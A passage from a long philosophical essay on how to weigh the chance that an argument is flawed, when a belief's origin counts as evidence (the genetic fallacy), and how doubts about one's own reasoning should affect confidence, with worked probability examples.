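Some real estimates have been far smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below one in 10^40 that black holes would cause a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Nobody could check an argument for such a figure well enough to rule out a flaw, so the full probability of disaster must also include the chance that the argument is wrong and a disaster follows.

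Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory, such as Newton's mechanics. They build a model of the particular case, with positions, masses and speeds, and then they calculate. Writing T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

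The theory and the model only have to be accurate enough for the question, so Newtonian mechanics can count as adequate even though it is not exactly true. The calculations have a separate factor because an arithmetic error is equally likely whether or not the theory is right.

Each part has failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat.

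Readers can catch the first kind of mistake by checking the sums, but they are much less likely to catch the third. Someone could have checked every line of Kelvin's calculation and found no errors. Kelvin's excellent record as a physicist wouldn't have helped either, because his colleagues had the same gap in their knowledge. A source's record is most informative about the kinds of error that vary between sources.

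For the size of P(¬A), the paper offers some rough figures:

- **Retractions.** Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- **Drug doses.** Hospital staff get the dose wrong roughly 1–2% of the time.
- **Published statistics.** In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the BMJ, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

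The paper uses the dosing figures to arrive at one in a thousand as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation. People who estimate risks are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to correct mistakes, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times better.

None of these figures is quite the right input for the formula, because some retractions are for misconduct, many flawed papers are never retracted, and a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion. But the figures would have to be about a million times too high for the chance of a flaw to be as low as one in a billion.

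The paper also describes a case in which experts missed a flaw. Physicists had estimated the risk that an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error per step would make it about 0.3% likely to contain a flaw. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed one. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up despite the flaw.

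### Where a flaw leaves the reader

The formula also needs P(X | ¬A), the probability of the event if the argument fails, which is usually harder to estimate. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains where to start estimating it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He would be much less confident of a win, because political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs more often than once in a billion times.

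Alexander argues that a bug in the model should move our estimate back towards 50%, even though the bug could just as easily have made the model's number too low as too high. The model was our reason for moving away from 50%, and the flaw takes that reason away. Similarly, if a madman reported that an angel had given the incumbent the same odds, we wouldn't adopt the figure just because it was as likely to be too low as too high.

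Someone who trusts the election model 99%, and would otherwise call the race even, should give the incumbent about a 99.5% chance of winning. The same reasoning limits how far any single argument should change an estimate. If a reader is 99% sure that an argument against some danger is sound, it can cut their estimate of the danger by a factor of at most about a hundred, however small the probability the argument arrives at. Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who put the odds that God created the living cell at 10^4,478,296 to 1. The arithmetic may well have been right, but the creationist had calculated the chance of a cell assembling in one particular random way and left out the chance that life began another way.

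A source's terrible record likewise undercuts the argument without rebutting its conclusion. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely before they hear the careless author's argument for it. They check the argument, with a 50% chance of catching a flaw if there is one, find nothing wrong, and so think it 33% likely to be sound. If the argument is unsound, the claim is still 50% likely, so its overall probability is 33% plus half of 67%, or about 67%. The careful author's argument would have raised it to about 97%.

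### Doubt that applies to every argument

The possibility of an unnoticed flaw doesn't give readers grounds to dismiss every argument they dislike. Any argument might have such a flaw, but the chance is much smaller for a three-line proof that thousands of people have checked than for a 20-step forecast by someone with a poor record, and the formula accounts for that difference. Allowing for unnoticed flaws also makes little difference to most everyday estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the same correction that doubles a risk of 0.001% raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. A reader who discounts one side's arguments for undetected flaws also has to discount the other side's by the same rule.

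The doubt can also shrink if a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion, because both would have to fail to leave the conclusion unsupported. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued in this way that any black holes it made would be harmless. The first argument was that they would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays create, so its survival suggests that they are harmless. If black holes could lose their charge too, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

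Even if we can't rule out that dropping a pencil would end the world, there is no plausible way for it to do so. Dropping it therefore seems no more dangerous than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. The paper accepts that its own argument may be flawed too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and we should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still brings the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

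A better objection is that the number they chose for P(X | ¬A), one in a thousand, may be far too high. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that the theory which led physicists to expect tiny black holes at the collider also predicts that they evaporate. If the theory is wrong, we lose our reason to think they would evaporate, but we also lose most of our reason to expect them at all. The commenter's argument could itself be flawed, but it does show that one in a thousand isn't a safe default. Alexander makes a similar exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, because a mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

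Other commenters worried about how people would use the essay. One thought that casual readers would take it as permission to raise the probability of any far-fetched idea from very small to moderately small. Another had estimated a 0.1% chance that Amanda Knox was guilty while she was still fighting her murder conviction in Italy. He had backed down when people treated that number as too confident for anyone, and he complained that they hadn't found anything wrong with his reasons. Alexander answered that he doubted the commenter could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015, but one verdict can't show whether 0.1% was the right number. Alexander suggested a test that might, in which both of them would assign probabilities to a long list of factual questions, such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean Sea, and compare their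 scores.

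## The view that the history of a belief can be a fair reason to doubt it

An argument's origin can show how often its author makes mistakes. It can also show why people believe the conclusion, and whether they would have believed it even if it were false. On the third position, such a history can be a fair reason to doubt a belief. Logic textbooks have long warned students against this reasoning, which they call the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here comes from *genesis*, not genes).

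### The fallacy and its history

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, although Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a book review eight years earlier. Cohen and Nagel described two mistakes, both slightly different from what people now mean by the term. One was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in stories about how the first people founded government by signing a contract. The other was to offer the history of a science or an institution in place of an analysis of its logical structure.

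The meaning of "genetic fallacy" has since widened, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, finds that textbook authors disagree about it. Some count any judgment of a belief by its origin as a fallacy, while others count only attempts to discredit a belief. One author in the second group explains that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability, but this would also rule out using an idea's origin to support it.

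Philosophers who call it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origins usually cite a distinction from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, how well the evidence supports it. He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled after the Nazis came to power and he lost his post in Berlin. The Nazis condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish" origin. Srinivasan cites Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach drew the distinction partly to rule out such attacks, as does Ward in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), though by Reichenbach's own standard this motive has no bearing on whether the distinction is a good one.

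The usual textbook example is August Kekulé, a chemist who dreamt of a snake eating its own tail and came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring. He later confirmed the idea by experiment. It would be silly to hear his experimental evidence and then object that he got the idea from a dream.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives another example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry asked whether they really wanted to follow the Nazis. This was a bad argument, because by then there was overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have discovered the harm without the Nazis.

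Boudry argues that most beliefs don't have evidence like that behind them. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a cup and it moves from letter to letter, spelling out messages, though nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing. This doesn't strictly prove that no ghost was involved, but it would be odd to deny that it makes a ghost less likely. Likewise, if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will rightly take the claim less seriously.

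Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). In his view, the mistake is to treat a belief's origin as decisive when there are other justifications for it. Without clear-cut evidence, he argues, we need to pay attention to where ideas came from. For example, people couldn't search through all the positions that the chess computer Deep Blue examined, so they trusted the moves it recommended because they knew how it searched for them. In the comments, Hal Finney proposed calling the legitimate kind of reasoning the "genetic heuristic", and Yudkowsky adopted the name.

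### Reasoning from a belief to its cause

Origins can count in a belief's favour too. Klement, writing before the 2004 Olympics, imagines being sure that they will take place in Athens without remembering how he learned this. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs by guessing. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or picked it up from some similar source, so he is probably right. He calls this *self-referential abduction*. (Abduction is inference to the best explanation.)

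He applies the same reasoning to a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem and wonders whether the proof is right. She may reassure herself that she rarely accepts a bad proof. Unlike the proof, this reassurance depends on how she came to believe that the proof works. If she then remembers that she finished it in a hurry, under pressure to publish, she should be less reassured. So even a reader who claims to have judged an argument purely on its merits may be relying on the history of their own belief that the argument is good.

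When an argument relies on the best explanation of a belief, critics can fairly challenge that explanation. Suppose a philosopher says that her moral theory must be true because its truth best explains why people have the intuitions they do. A critic can reply that their upbringing explains the intuitions better. This reply doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because the philosopher's own argument depends on what caused the intuitions. If the critic is right, her argument fails, though her theory might still be true.

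### How a history can weaken or strengthen a belief

In *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, McBrayer (2018) denies that the genetic fallacy exists. If you draw a marble from an urn in which 90% of the marbles are white, you have good reason to think yours is white before you look. Likewise, if a belief came from a process that produces true beliefs 90% of the time, you have good reason to think it is true.

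He uses the example of a fuel gauge to sort the effects that a belief's history can have. You believe that your new car has a full tank because the needle points to "full", and a friend investigates the gauge. If your friend finds that it works, your belief gets stronger. If he finds that someone has cut the wire, so that the needle moves at random, he has undercut your reason for the belief. If he finds that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the needle points to "full" only when the tank is empty, he has undercut your reason and also given you a reason to think the tank is empty.

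Some invented numbers make it possible to say how much each discovery matters. Suppose that 10,000 cars have full tanks and 10,000 have empty ones. In each group 98% of the gauges work, 1% have a cut wire and point to "full" half the time, and 1% work backwards. Then exactly 10,000 needles point to "full":

| State of the gauge | Full tanks reading "full" | Empty tanks reading "full" | Chance that the tank is full |
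|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 9,850 | 150 | 98.5% |
| Works | 9,800 | 0 | 100% |
| Cut wire | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Works backwards | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A cut wire in a fuel gauge is unrelated to how much fuel is in the tank, but if the gauge reads "full", finding a cut wire makes a full tank much less likely. Among cars with that reading, a third of those with empty tanks have cut wires, compared with about 0.5% of those with full ones. The reading is a collider because both the wire and the fuel level affect it, just as two dice both affect their total.

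This suggests a general test for an appeal to origin. Does the fact about origin change the probability that the belief is true, given the other support we now have for it? In terms of odds, we need the likelihood ratio of the origin fact:

P(origin fact | belief true, other support) / P(origin fact | belief false, other support)

The origin is irrelevant if this ratio is 1.

Klement and McBrayer both say that a belief's history is evidence against it when the process behind it produces mostly false beliefs. The ratio also shows that this shortcut works for yes-or-no questions where we start at even odds, but not in general. A tipster who picks the winner of a hundred-horse race one time in ten is wrong 90% of the time, yet when he picks a horse, its chance of winning rises from 1% to 10%. We should therefore compare how often the process is right with how likely we would have thought the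 belief was without it.

### Three cases

Given decades of medical research, learning about the Nazi ban on smoking shouldn't change anyone's view of the risk. Hitler intensely disliked smoking and might well have wanted a ban whether or not it caused cancer, so the ban has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it was about as likely in either case.

McBrayer borrows the next case from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and you discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. Another pill makes people believe he won. If you can't remember anything else about the battle, your conviction was good evidence before you heard about the pill, because people usually get such convictions from teachers and books, and perhaps 95% of them are true. Once you know about the pill, your confidence should return to 50%, or whatever it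 would have been with no information. But a historian who has studied the war and walked the battlefield can more or less ignore the pill, and anyone else can regain their confidence in a few seconds by looking up who won.

The pill is also a problem for McBrayer's claim that a history can undercut a belief only if the cause of the belief is also the evidence for it. A pill isn't evidence about Waterloo, yet he agrees that learning about the pill should leave a non-historian undecided. Klement's Olympics example explains why. The non-historian's conviction was itself the evidence, and the pill shows that this conviction was not a sign of anything about Napoleon.

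The last case is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe, which Klement gives as a rare example of a method that leads people to false beliefs. If his parents are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, he will be right on 20%. Someone who thought both answers to one of those questions equally likely, and then learned what he believed and why, should put the chance that he is right at 20%, so the origin of his belief is evidence against the belief itself.

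Boudry holds that a belief's history is irrelevant only if there is rock-solid independent support for it, but weaker support can be enough. Suppose a computer picks one of two equally likely hypotheses at random, and an experiment then favours it by three to one. We are only 75% sure of the hypothesis, but knowing that the computer picked it at random doesn't change that figure. Yet even fairly good evidence can leave the origin important. If McBrayer's marble looks black in a dim room where you judge colours correctly 80% of the time, there is still only a 31% chance that it is black, because so few of the marbles in the urn are black.

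### Where the test is hard to apply

The "other support" in the test has to be independent of the suspect origin, and people can easily misjudge whether it is. Yudkowsky points out that once we have an idea, we tend to find support for it everywhere. He therefore advises people who lose faith in a source to doubt everything that came from it, without assuming that all of it is false. His example is people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible but still think it is full of indispensable ethical wisdom.

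Suppose someone accepted ten unrelated claims from a source that turns out to be right only half the time. The chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. If they still believe all ten after reconsidering, they probably haven't reconsidered very hard, or the source has also influenced the standards they judge claims by. Sometimes people can't tell which beliefs to reconsider. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* had a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar, and found that he remembered some of the friend's claims as facts after forgetting who had told him.

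It can also be hard to say what process produced a belief. Some psychologists trace belief in gods to a mental mechanism that makes us quick to detect other minds, because our ancestors were safer mistaking the wind for an enemy than mistaking an enemy for the wind. McBrayer asks how reliable this mechanism is. The answer depends on which cases we count, and the psychology doesn't determine that. The mechanism is good at detecting other people, so it seems to lend religious belief some support if we include those cases. It looks much less reliable if we count only invisible beings, because many of those it has led people to believe in are fairies, goblins and trolls.

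Srinivasan finds the same difficulty in politics. A critic says that she holds feminist views only because of her education, and that a different education would have given her different views. She would answer that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, not simply from what she was taught. The critic will reply that she can call this a better method only by assuming that feminism is right. Srinivasan sees no neutral way to decide between the two descriptions. She adds that the critic's principles about knowledge also depend on where and when he studied philosophy, so he may have undermined his own argument.

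I think this shows that such arguments rarely settle anything between people who already disagree, but not that a belief's history carries no information. Believers and sceptics about the Ouija board can agree to test whether the cup still spells words when the participants can't see the letters. But people who disagree about feminism or the existence of God have no agreed record of past successes from which to estimate the ratio.

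Even when the ratio is clear, a critic may apply it to the wrong evidence. Joseph Bulbulia argues that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods existed, so its popularity is not evidence for them. McBrayer accepts the calculation but calls it a hollow victory, because virtually no believer cites the popularity of belief as a reason. This seems too quick, since Klement says that intelligent students have often given him arguments of roughly this kind, and Boudry lists the universality of religion among the usual grounds for it.

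### Thinking it and saying it

In 2014, a contributor to the forum where Finney proposed the name "genetic heuristic" argued that people use the heuristic too little. People differ enormously in reliability, and anyone who ignores who is speaking loses that information. A belief's history is especially useful when the claim is hard to assess but its source is easy to assess. Patterns in a person's judgments can also suggest bias. If Eric ranks his acquaintances in almost the same order for friendliness, beauty and intelligence, he is probably letting one impression influence the others. The contributor accepted that people who are bad at judging others should stick to the arguments. The contributor had no data on how often people use the heuristic, but experiments on ad hominem arguments can partly answer that question.

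This kind of reasoning is often harmless in private but causes trouble in public. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis imagined a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large bank balance. Lewis wrote that the way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the arithmetic, and that it makes sense to ask what led the man astray only if the arithmetic is wrong. He thought people had got into the habit of skipping the check, and that since each side can do this to the other, the habit would eventually discredit reasoning altogether.

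Lewis overstates when he says that the man's psychology can never tell us anything. If nobody can see the accounts, the man's history of optimism about money is a fair reason for doubt. But when the accounts are available, Lewis is right that we should check them before considering the man's psychology, and Yudkowsky's rule of debate follows the same order.

The test suggests another reason to be careful about citing a belief's origin in public. The ratio depends on what other support a person has, so the same fact about an origin can matter to one listener and not to another, as the pill matters to the non-historian but not to the historian. A speaker can't adjust for this with a mixed audience. Many listeners will also mistake an undercutter for a rebuttal, and think worse of gun control because a politician supports it only to win votes.

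Almost any large movement has someone disreputable in its past. A critic who looks for such a person will usually find one whether the movement's claims are true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### When an author has behaved badly

Universities face a version of this question when a scholar turns out to have harassed students or made racist remarks. There may be moral reasons to stop inviting or citing the person. Bastian (2025), in *Turning Our Backs*, sets those aside and asks whether the misconduct could also be evidence about the work.

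She first considers whether misconduct could undercut the work in Pollock's sense, and concludes that it can't. A reader who learned something from a carefully researched paper did nothing wrong in forming the belief, and the author's behaviour elsewhere doesn't alter the research behind it. But misconduct could be higher-order evidence, like Aisha's altitude, if it suggests that the author's thinking is unreliable. She calls this the Competence Argument:

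1. Putting forward well-supported claims in a field takes a certain competence.
2. Some kinds of behaviour are evidence that a person lacks it.
3. So such behaviour is evidence that the person can't put forward well-supported claims in that field.

A historian's public denial of the Holocaust is plausibly evidence of poor judgment in history, since it flouts the standards that historians have to meet. Transphobia seems to be much weaker evidence against a logician, because prejudice against transgender people seems to have little to do with the ability to construct a proof. Cases in between depend on how widely we draw the field. Kant's racism and Aristotle's sexism might be evidence of poor judgment throughout philosophy, only in ethics, or only in what they wrote about race and sex. Bastian doesn't choose between these readings, and she thinks other considerations, such as the value of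 the work, may outweigh the evidence in any case.

The second premise depends on a difference in rates, since behaviour is evidence of incompetence only if it is more common among incompetent people. Bastian suggests that a moral philosopher who harasses students might lack ethical awareness, but she also cites research indicating that moral philosophers may not be especially moral people. If competent and incompetent ethicists harass students equally often, harassment is not evidence about the quality of an ethicist's arguments, even if it is evidence about the ethicist's character.

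She also discusses what happens when people discover that someone they despise shares one of their beliefs. Neil Levy answers that the discovery is a reason to worry if the belief expresses what they despise in that person. Someone who thinks that refugees commit more crimes than other groups, and learns that a white nationalist agrees, has reason to check how they came to think so, but sharing a transphobic logician's views about logic gives no such reason.

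Bastian assumes that readers take the author's word for things, and how much they do so varies widely by field. They can check a logician's proof themselves, but few will visit the archive to see whether a historian quoted a letter fairly. Misconduct in the research itself is the clearest case, because a reader can check every line of a biology paper without discovering that its author labelled the samples hours later, from memory.

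## The view that doubts about one's own reasoning count against what one has checked

The problem discussed so far is that a reader checking an argument might miss a flaw. On the fourth position, doubt can remain even when the argument has no flaw and the reader made no mistake. People who have good reason to think their reasoning was impaired should, on this view, become less confident in their conclusions, however well they reasoned.

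The main example is Aisha, the pilot who correctly worked out that she had enough fuel before noticing that she might be short of oxygen. Her readings make it 99% likely that she can reach Hawaii, but pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues that it would be unreasonable for her to stay confident, even if the altitude has had no effect on her. She has evidence that she has been reasoning in ways that she herself thinks are no good. (He doesn't think the same of learning that one's upbringing shaped one's standards, as long as one lives up to them.)

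Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives an example from pure logic. Experimenters tell you that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and ask what follows. You correctly answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell you that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, although they feel normal. You have also watched videos of people on the drug confidently defending absurd answers. Christensen thinks your confidence in your answer should drop sharply.

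Aisha can't dismiss the worry that the altitude has affected her reasoning by arguing that she concluded she has enough fuel and her readings support that conclusion. A pilot whose reasoning had failed completely could make the same argument and find it just as convincing.

It is harder to explain why she should lose confidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye imagines a detective who concludes from fingerprints and witnesses that Jack is the murderer, and then learns that a drug has made his verdicts in murder cases no better than coin flips. If he had learned that somebody planted the fingerprints, he could say that they don't point to Jack after all. Learning about the drug gives him no reason to say that, and it isn't evidence that Jack is innocent. So all his evidence together still seems to support his conclusion.

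The doubt also depends on who is thinking. A colleague on the ground who has the same readings and knows Aisha's altitude has no reason to doubt his own calculation.

### Does the evidence screen off the judgment?

Weatherson turns the puzzle into a question about screening off. In Aisha's case, let E be her readings, and let J be the fact that she has judged, on the basis of E, that she has enough fuel. There are three ways to count her evidence:

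1. Both E and J count.
2. Only E counts, because E screens off J.
3. Only J counts, because J screens off E.

J is certainly evidence for somebody. A passenger who can't read the gauges learns something from hearing that the pilot thinks there is enough fuel. But Aisha arrived at J only by way of E, so if she counts both, she seems to count the same evidence twice. She can avoid that by dropping either one. Writing G for "there is enough fuel", the two ways of doing so are:

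E screens off J: P(G | E, J) = P(G | E)

J screens off E: P(G | E, J) = P(G | J)

The first equation is Yudkowsky's, with the reader's own verdict in place of the expert's. If it holds, then once we have the readings, it doesn't matter who interpreted them or what condition that person was in, and Aisha should stay at 99%. This is the philosophers' version of the claim that an argument's merits screen off its origins, applied to the origins of the reader's own opinion.

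If the second equation holds, Aisha has to treat her conclusion as her passenger does, as a claim by a pilot with a certain record of accuracy. A claim by a pilot who is right half the time gives her no evidence either way, so she should go back to whatever she thought before she looked at the gauges.

Counting the readings and the verdict as separate pieces of evidence wouldn't explain why she should lose confidence. A verdict that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding it to the readings leaves her 99% confident.

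Weatherson doesn't believe that judgments screen evidence, but he thinks several well-known views depend on the idea. One is Christensen's treatment of the drugged logic student. If the student still has the two facts about bulls as evidence, she has a proof that Ferdinand isn't one, and the drug doesn't affect the proof. The drug takes her evidence away only if her evidence is now just the fact that she judged the answer to be "not a bull". Christensen doesn't argue this way, but Weatherson sees no other way to support the conclusion.

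Another such view is the *equal weight view* of disagreement, which Elga (2006) defends in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose two friends split a $70 restaurant bill and each add a 20% tip. One works out in his head that they owe $42 each, while the other gets $45. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often. On the equal weight view, each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Each should trust their own answer only as much as they would have expected, before doing the sum, to be right if they disagreed.

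If each friend's only evidence is their own judgment, the two answers should count equally. But if the arithmetic still counts, the friend who got $42 has further evidence, because half of $70 is $35, and adding 20% makes $42. He might conclude that his friend is worse at sums than he had thought. Elga finds this absurd. According to *Reflection and Disagreement*, anyone who rejects equal weight has to allow that you could reasonably come to think yourself better than an adviser just by noting the cases where she disagrees with you. Weatherson thinks this can be reasonable, since you can see from the arithmetic that she is wrong.

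### Two objections from Weatherson

One of Weatherson's arguments against the idea that judgments screen evidence uses a medical example from Christensen. A junior doctor prescribes a drug and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He ought to get someone else to check the dose, and Christensen takes this to show that he should be less confident that the dose is right. Weatherson suggests another explanation for why he ought to have it checked. Doctors have a duty to do no harm, so perhaps a doctor who prescribes a drug must know that it is right and also know that he knows.

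To separate the two explanations, Weatherson changes the example so that tiredness makes doctors too cautious:

1. Helen has been on duty for 12 hours. She knows that doctors at this stage of a shift tend to be less sure of their diagnoses than they should be. She happens to be immune to this, but has no reason to think so.
2. She judges that a patient in some discomfort should probably have 100 micrograms of a drug. On some realistic explanations of his symptoms the drug would harm him, and further tests would rule those out.
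3. If her judgment screens off the symptoms, all she has to go on is that an over-cautious doctor thinks the dose is probably right. That makes it very likely to be right, so she should skip the tests.
4. But skipping them would be terrible medicine, so the symptoms must still count.

Christensen's supporters can use Weatherson's explanation against him. If the duty to do no harm can stop a doctor from acting on a belief she is entitled to hold, then Helen might be entitled to more confidence in the dose and still have to run the tests. It would also help to know how patients of drowsy doctors have fared. If 9,999 out of 10,000 did well on doses that such doctors had called "probably right", further tests might be a waste of time.

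Weatherson's other argument is that once judgments start to replace evidence, nothing stops them:

1. Aisha judges from her readings that she has enough fuel, and this judgment, J, replaces the readings.
2. She considers J along with what she knows about pilots, and makes a new judgment, J′.
3. J′ is a judgment based on J, so it replaces J, and the next judgment will replace J′.

As Weatherson puts it, "The poor agent has no unscreened evidence left!"

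The regress would be harmless if each new judgment agreed with the last one, and one could say that a rational person makes only judgments that survive this kind of reflection. Weatherson answers with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When the fan's confidence in a result is x, the rational confidence is

y = x + sin(2πx) / 50

If he is 75% sure that the home team will win, he should be 73% sure. But the same formula then applies to 73%, which gives 71%, and so on towards 50%. The formula leaves only 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged. It would be absurd to say that he can't rationally hold any other opinion about a baseball game, especially when one team is much stronger.

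Someone could instead correct their first judgment and stop there. Weatherson thinks stopping there is arbitrary, and that if we have to stop somewhere, the natural place is the evidence itself. Imagine a woman who knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She has made mistakes with simple sums before, but she vastly overestimates how likely she is to have made one. She could doubt that there are four pieces of fruit, or question that doubt. Weatherson thinks she should just believe that there are four.

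He seems right about the fruit, but correcting a judgment only once isn't always arbitrary. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, we subtract two degrees only once, because the record that revealed the fault was of raw readings. A record of pilots' first calculations can work in the same way. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, likewise sees no regress in treating some complex reasoning as an instrument reading, as long as we don't treat every inference that way. Adding two and two may not need such treatment even if a fuel calculation at high altitude does.

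The regress does return for people whose corrections are as bad as their first thoughts. Andy Egan and Elga describe a navigator who tends to pick the wrong road even after second-guessing himself. They conclude that he should have no opinion about which way to turn and should let somebody else decide whenever possible.

### Letting both count

The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks that the evidence and people's judgments about it both matter. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he objects that the equal weight view makes rational belief too easy to come by. Suppose two people share evidence that makes a claim 30% likely. Both misread it badly, and one ends up 70% confident while the other is 90% confident. They then give each other's opinions equal weight and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable opinion for them to hold, even though they have only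 averaged two mistakes.

Christensen replies that we can still criticise someone who misreads the evidence and then responds properly to disagreement. That person has done one thing right, but is less rational than someone who also read the evidence properly.

Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that people who have read the evidence correctly can ignore anyone who disagrees. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. She recognises that the proof is sound and is practically certain of the result. Then she shows it to several colleagues separately, and each studies it and declares it unsound. They are all wrong, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain, because that would mean treating it as certain that all the mistakes were theirs. And if their combined disagreement should lower her confidence, the first colleague's disagreement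 should already have lowered it a little.

He doesn't think one colleague's doubts should bring her confidence down to 50%, though. A proof that she correctly recognises as one is about as strong as evidence gets. On his *total evidence view*, how much the doubts matter depends on how strong the original evidence is and how many people have judged it independently, and no general formula determines the result.

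This seems a fair description of how we would judge the mathematician if we knew her proof was sound, but it is less helpful to her. How confident she should be depends partly on whether she has recognised a sound proof, and a mathematician with a subtly flawed proof might feel exactly as she does. Kelly accepts that the two might feel the same but denies that this makes their beliefs equally reasonable.

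### Setting confidence by reliability

*Calibrationists* specify how confident a person should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule, stated by the philosopher Roger White, that people's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable they would beforehand have expected to be on the question. If Aisha would have expected beforehand to be right half the time, she should be 50% confident in her conclusion.

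Taken literally, the rule leaves out how likely the conclusion was to begin with, and calibrationists need to put that back. Schoenfield gives the formula for an instrument that answers yes or no and is equally reliable either way. If p is the probability of G before the reading and r is the instrument's reliability, then:

P(G | reading is "G") = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

This is the same calculation as for the medical test, with the reader in place of the test. When r is 50%, the answer is always p, so a reader whose judgment is no better than chance ends up with the same probability they started with.

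An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the views are. Suppose the tank holds enough fuel on 80% of such flights, and a pilot knows this before she looks at her readings. The readings make it 99% likely that she has enough, and she works this out correctly. Then she learns that pilots at her altitude reach the right answer only 60% of the time, whether or not there is enough fuel.

| How she counts her evidence | Confidence that there is enough fuel |
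|---|---|
| The readings screen off her judgment | 99% |
| The readings and her judgment count separately | 99.3% |
| Both count, as Kelly proposes | Below 99%, with no formula for how far |
| Her judgment screens off the readings, and she starts from 80% | 86% |
| White's rule, taken literally | 60% |

If she needs to be 95% sure before she heads out over the ocean, she should go ahead according to the first two views and turn back according to the last two. Kelly's view doesn't settle which she should do.

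We can check the 86% by counting. Out of 100 flights, 80 have enough fuel, and 48 of those pilots conclude that they do. Of the 20 pilots without enough fuel, 8 also conclude that they have enough. So 56 pilots think they have enough, and 48 of them, or about 86%, are right. But among pilots whose readings make enough fuel 99% likely, only one in a hundred runs out. The disagreement is largely about which group our pilot should count herself in. She belongs to the safer one, but as far as she can tell, she might be one of the 8 who are wrong.

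### The case for standing by the evidence

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that such doubts cannot defeat a well-supported belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument is clearest if Aisha's readings strictly guarantee that she has enough fuel. They still guarantee it after she notices her altitude, because learning something new doesn't remove what she already knew. So if rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, Aisha would break a rule of rationality by suspending judgment.

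Adding an exception to the rule for people who might be impaired would presumably not be enough, because if doubts can defeat the original rule, they can also defeat the amended one, which would then need its own exception. Eventually we need a rule that people should follow whatever doubts they have about it, and it is unclear why that shouldn't be the original rule. Elga accepts that some rules must be exempt from doubt, and thinks the rule for responding to disagreement is one of them. Christensen thinks instead that people should follow that rule even when they have reason to doubt it.

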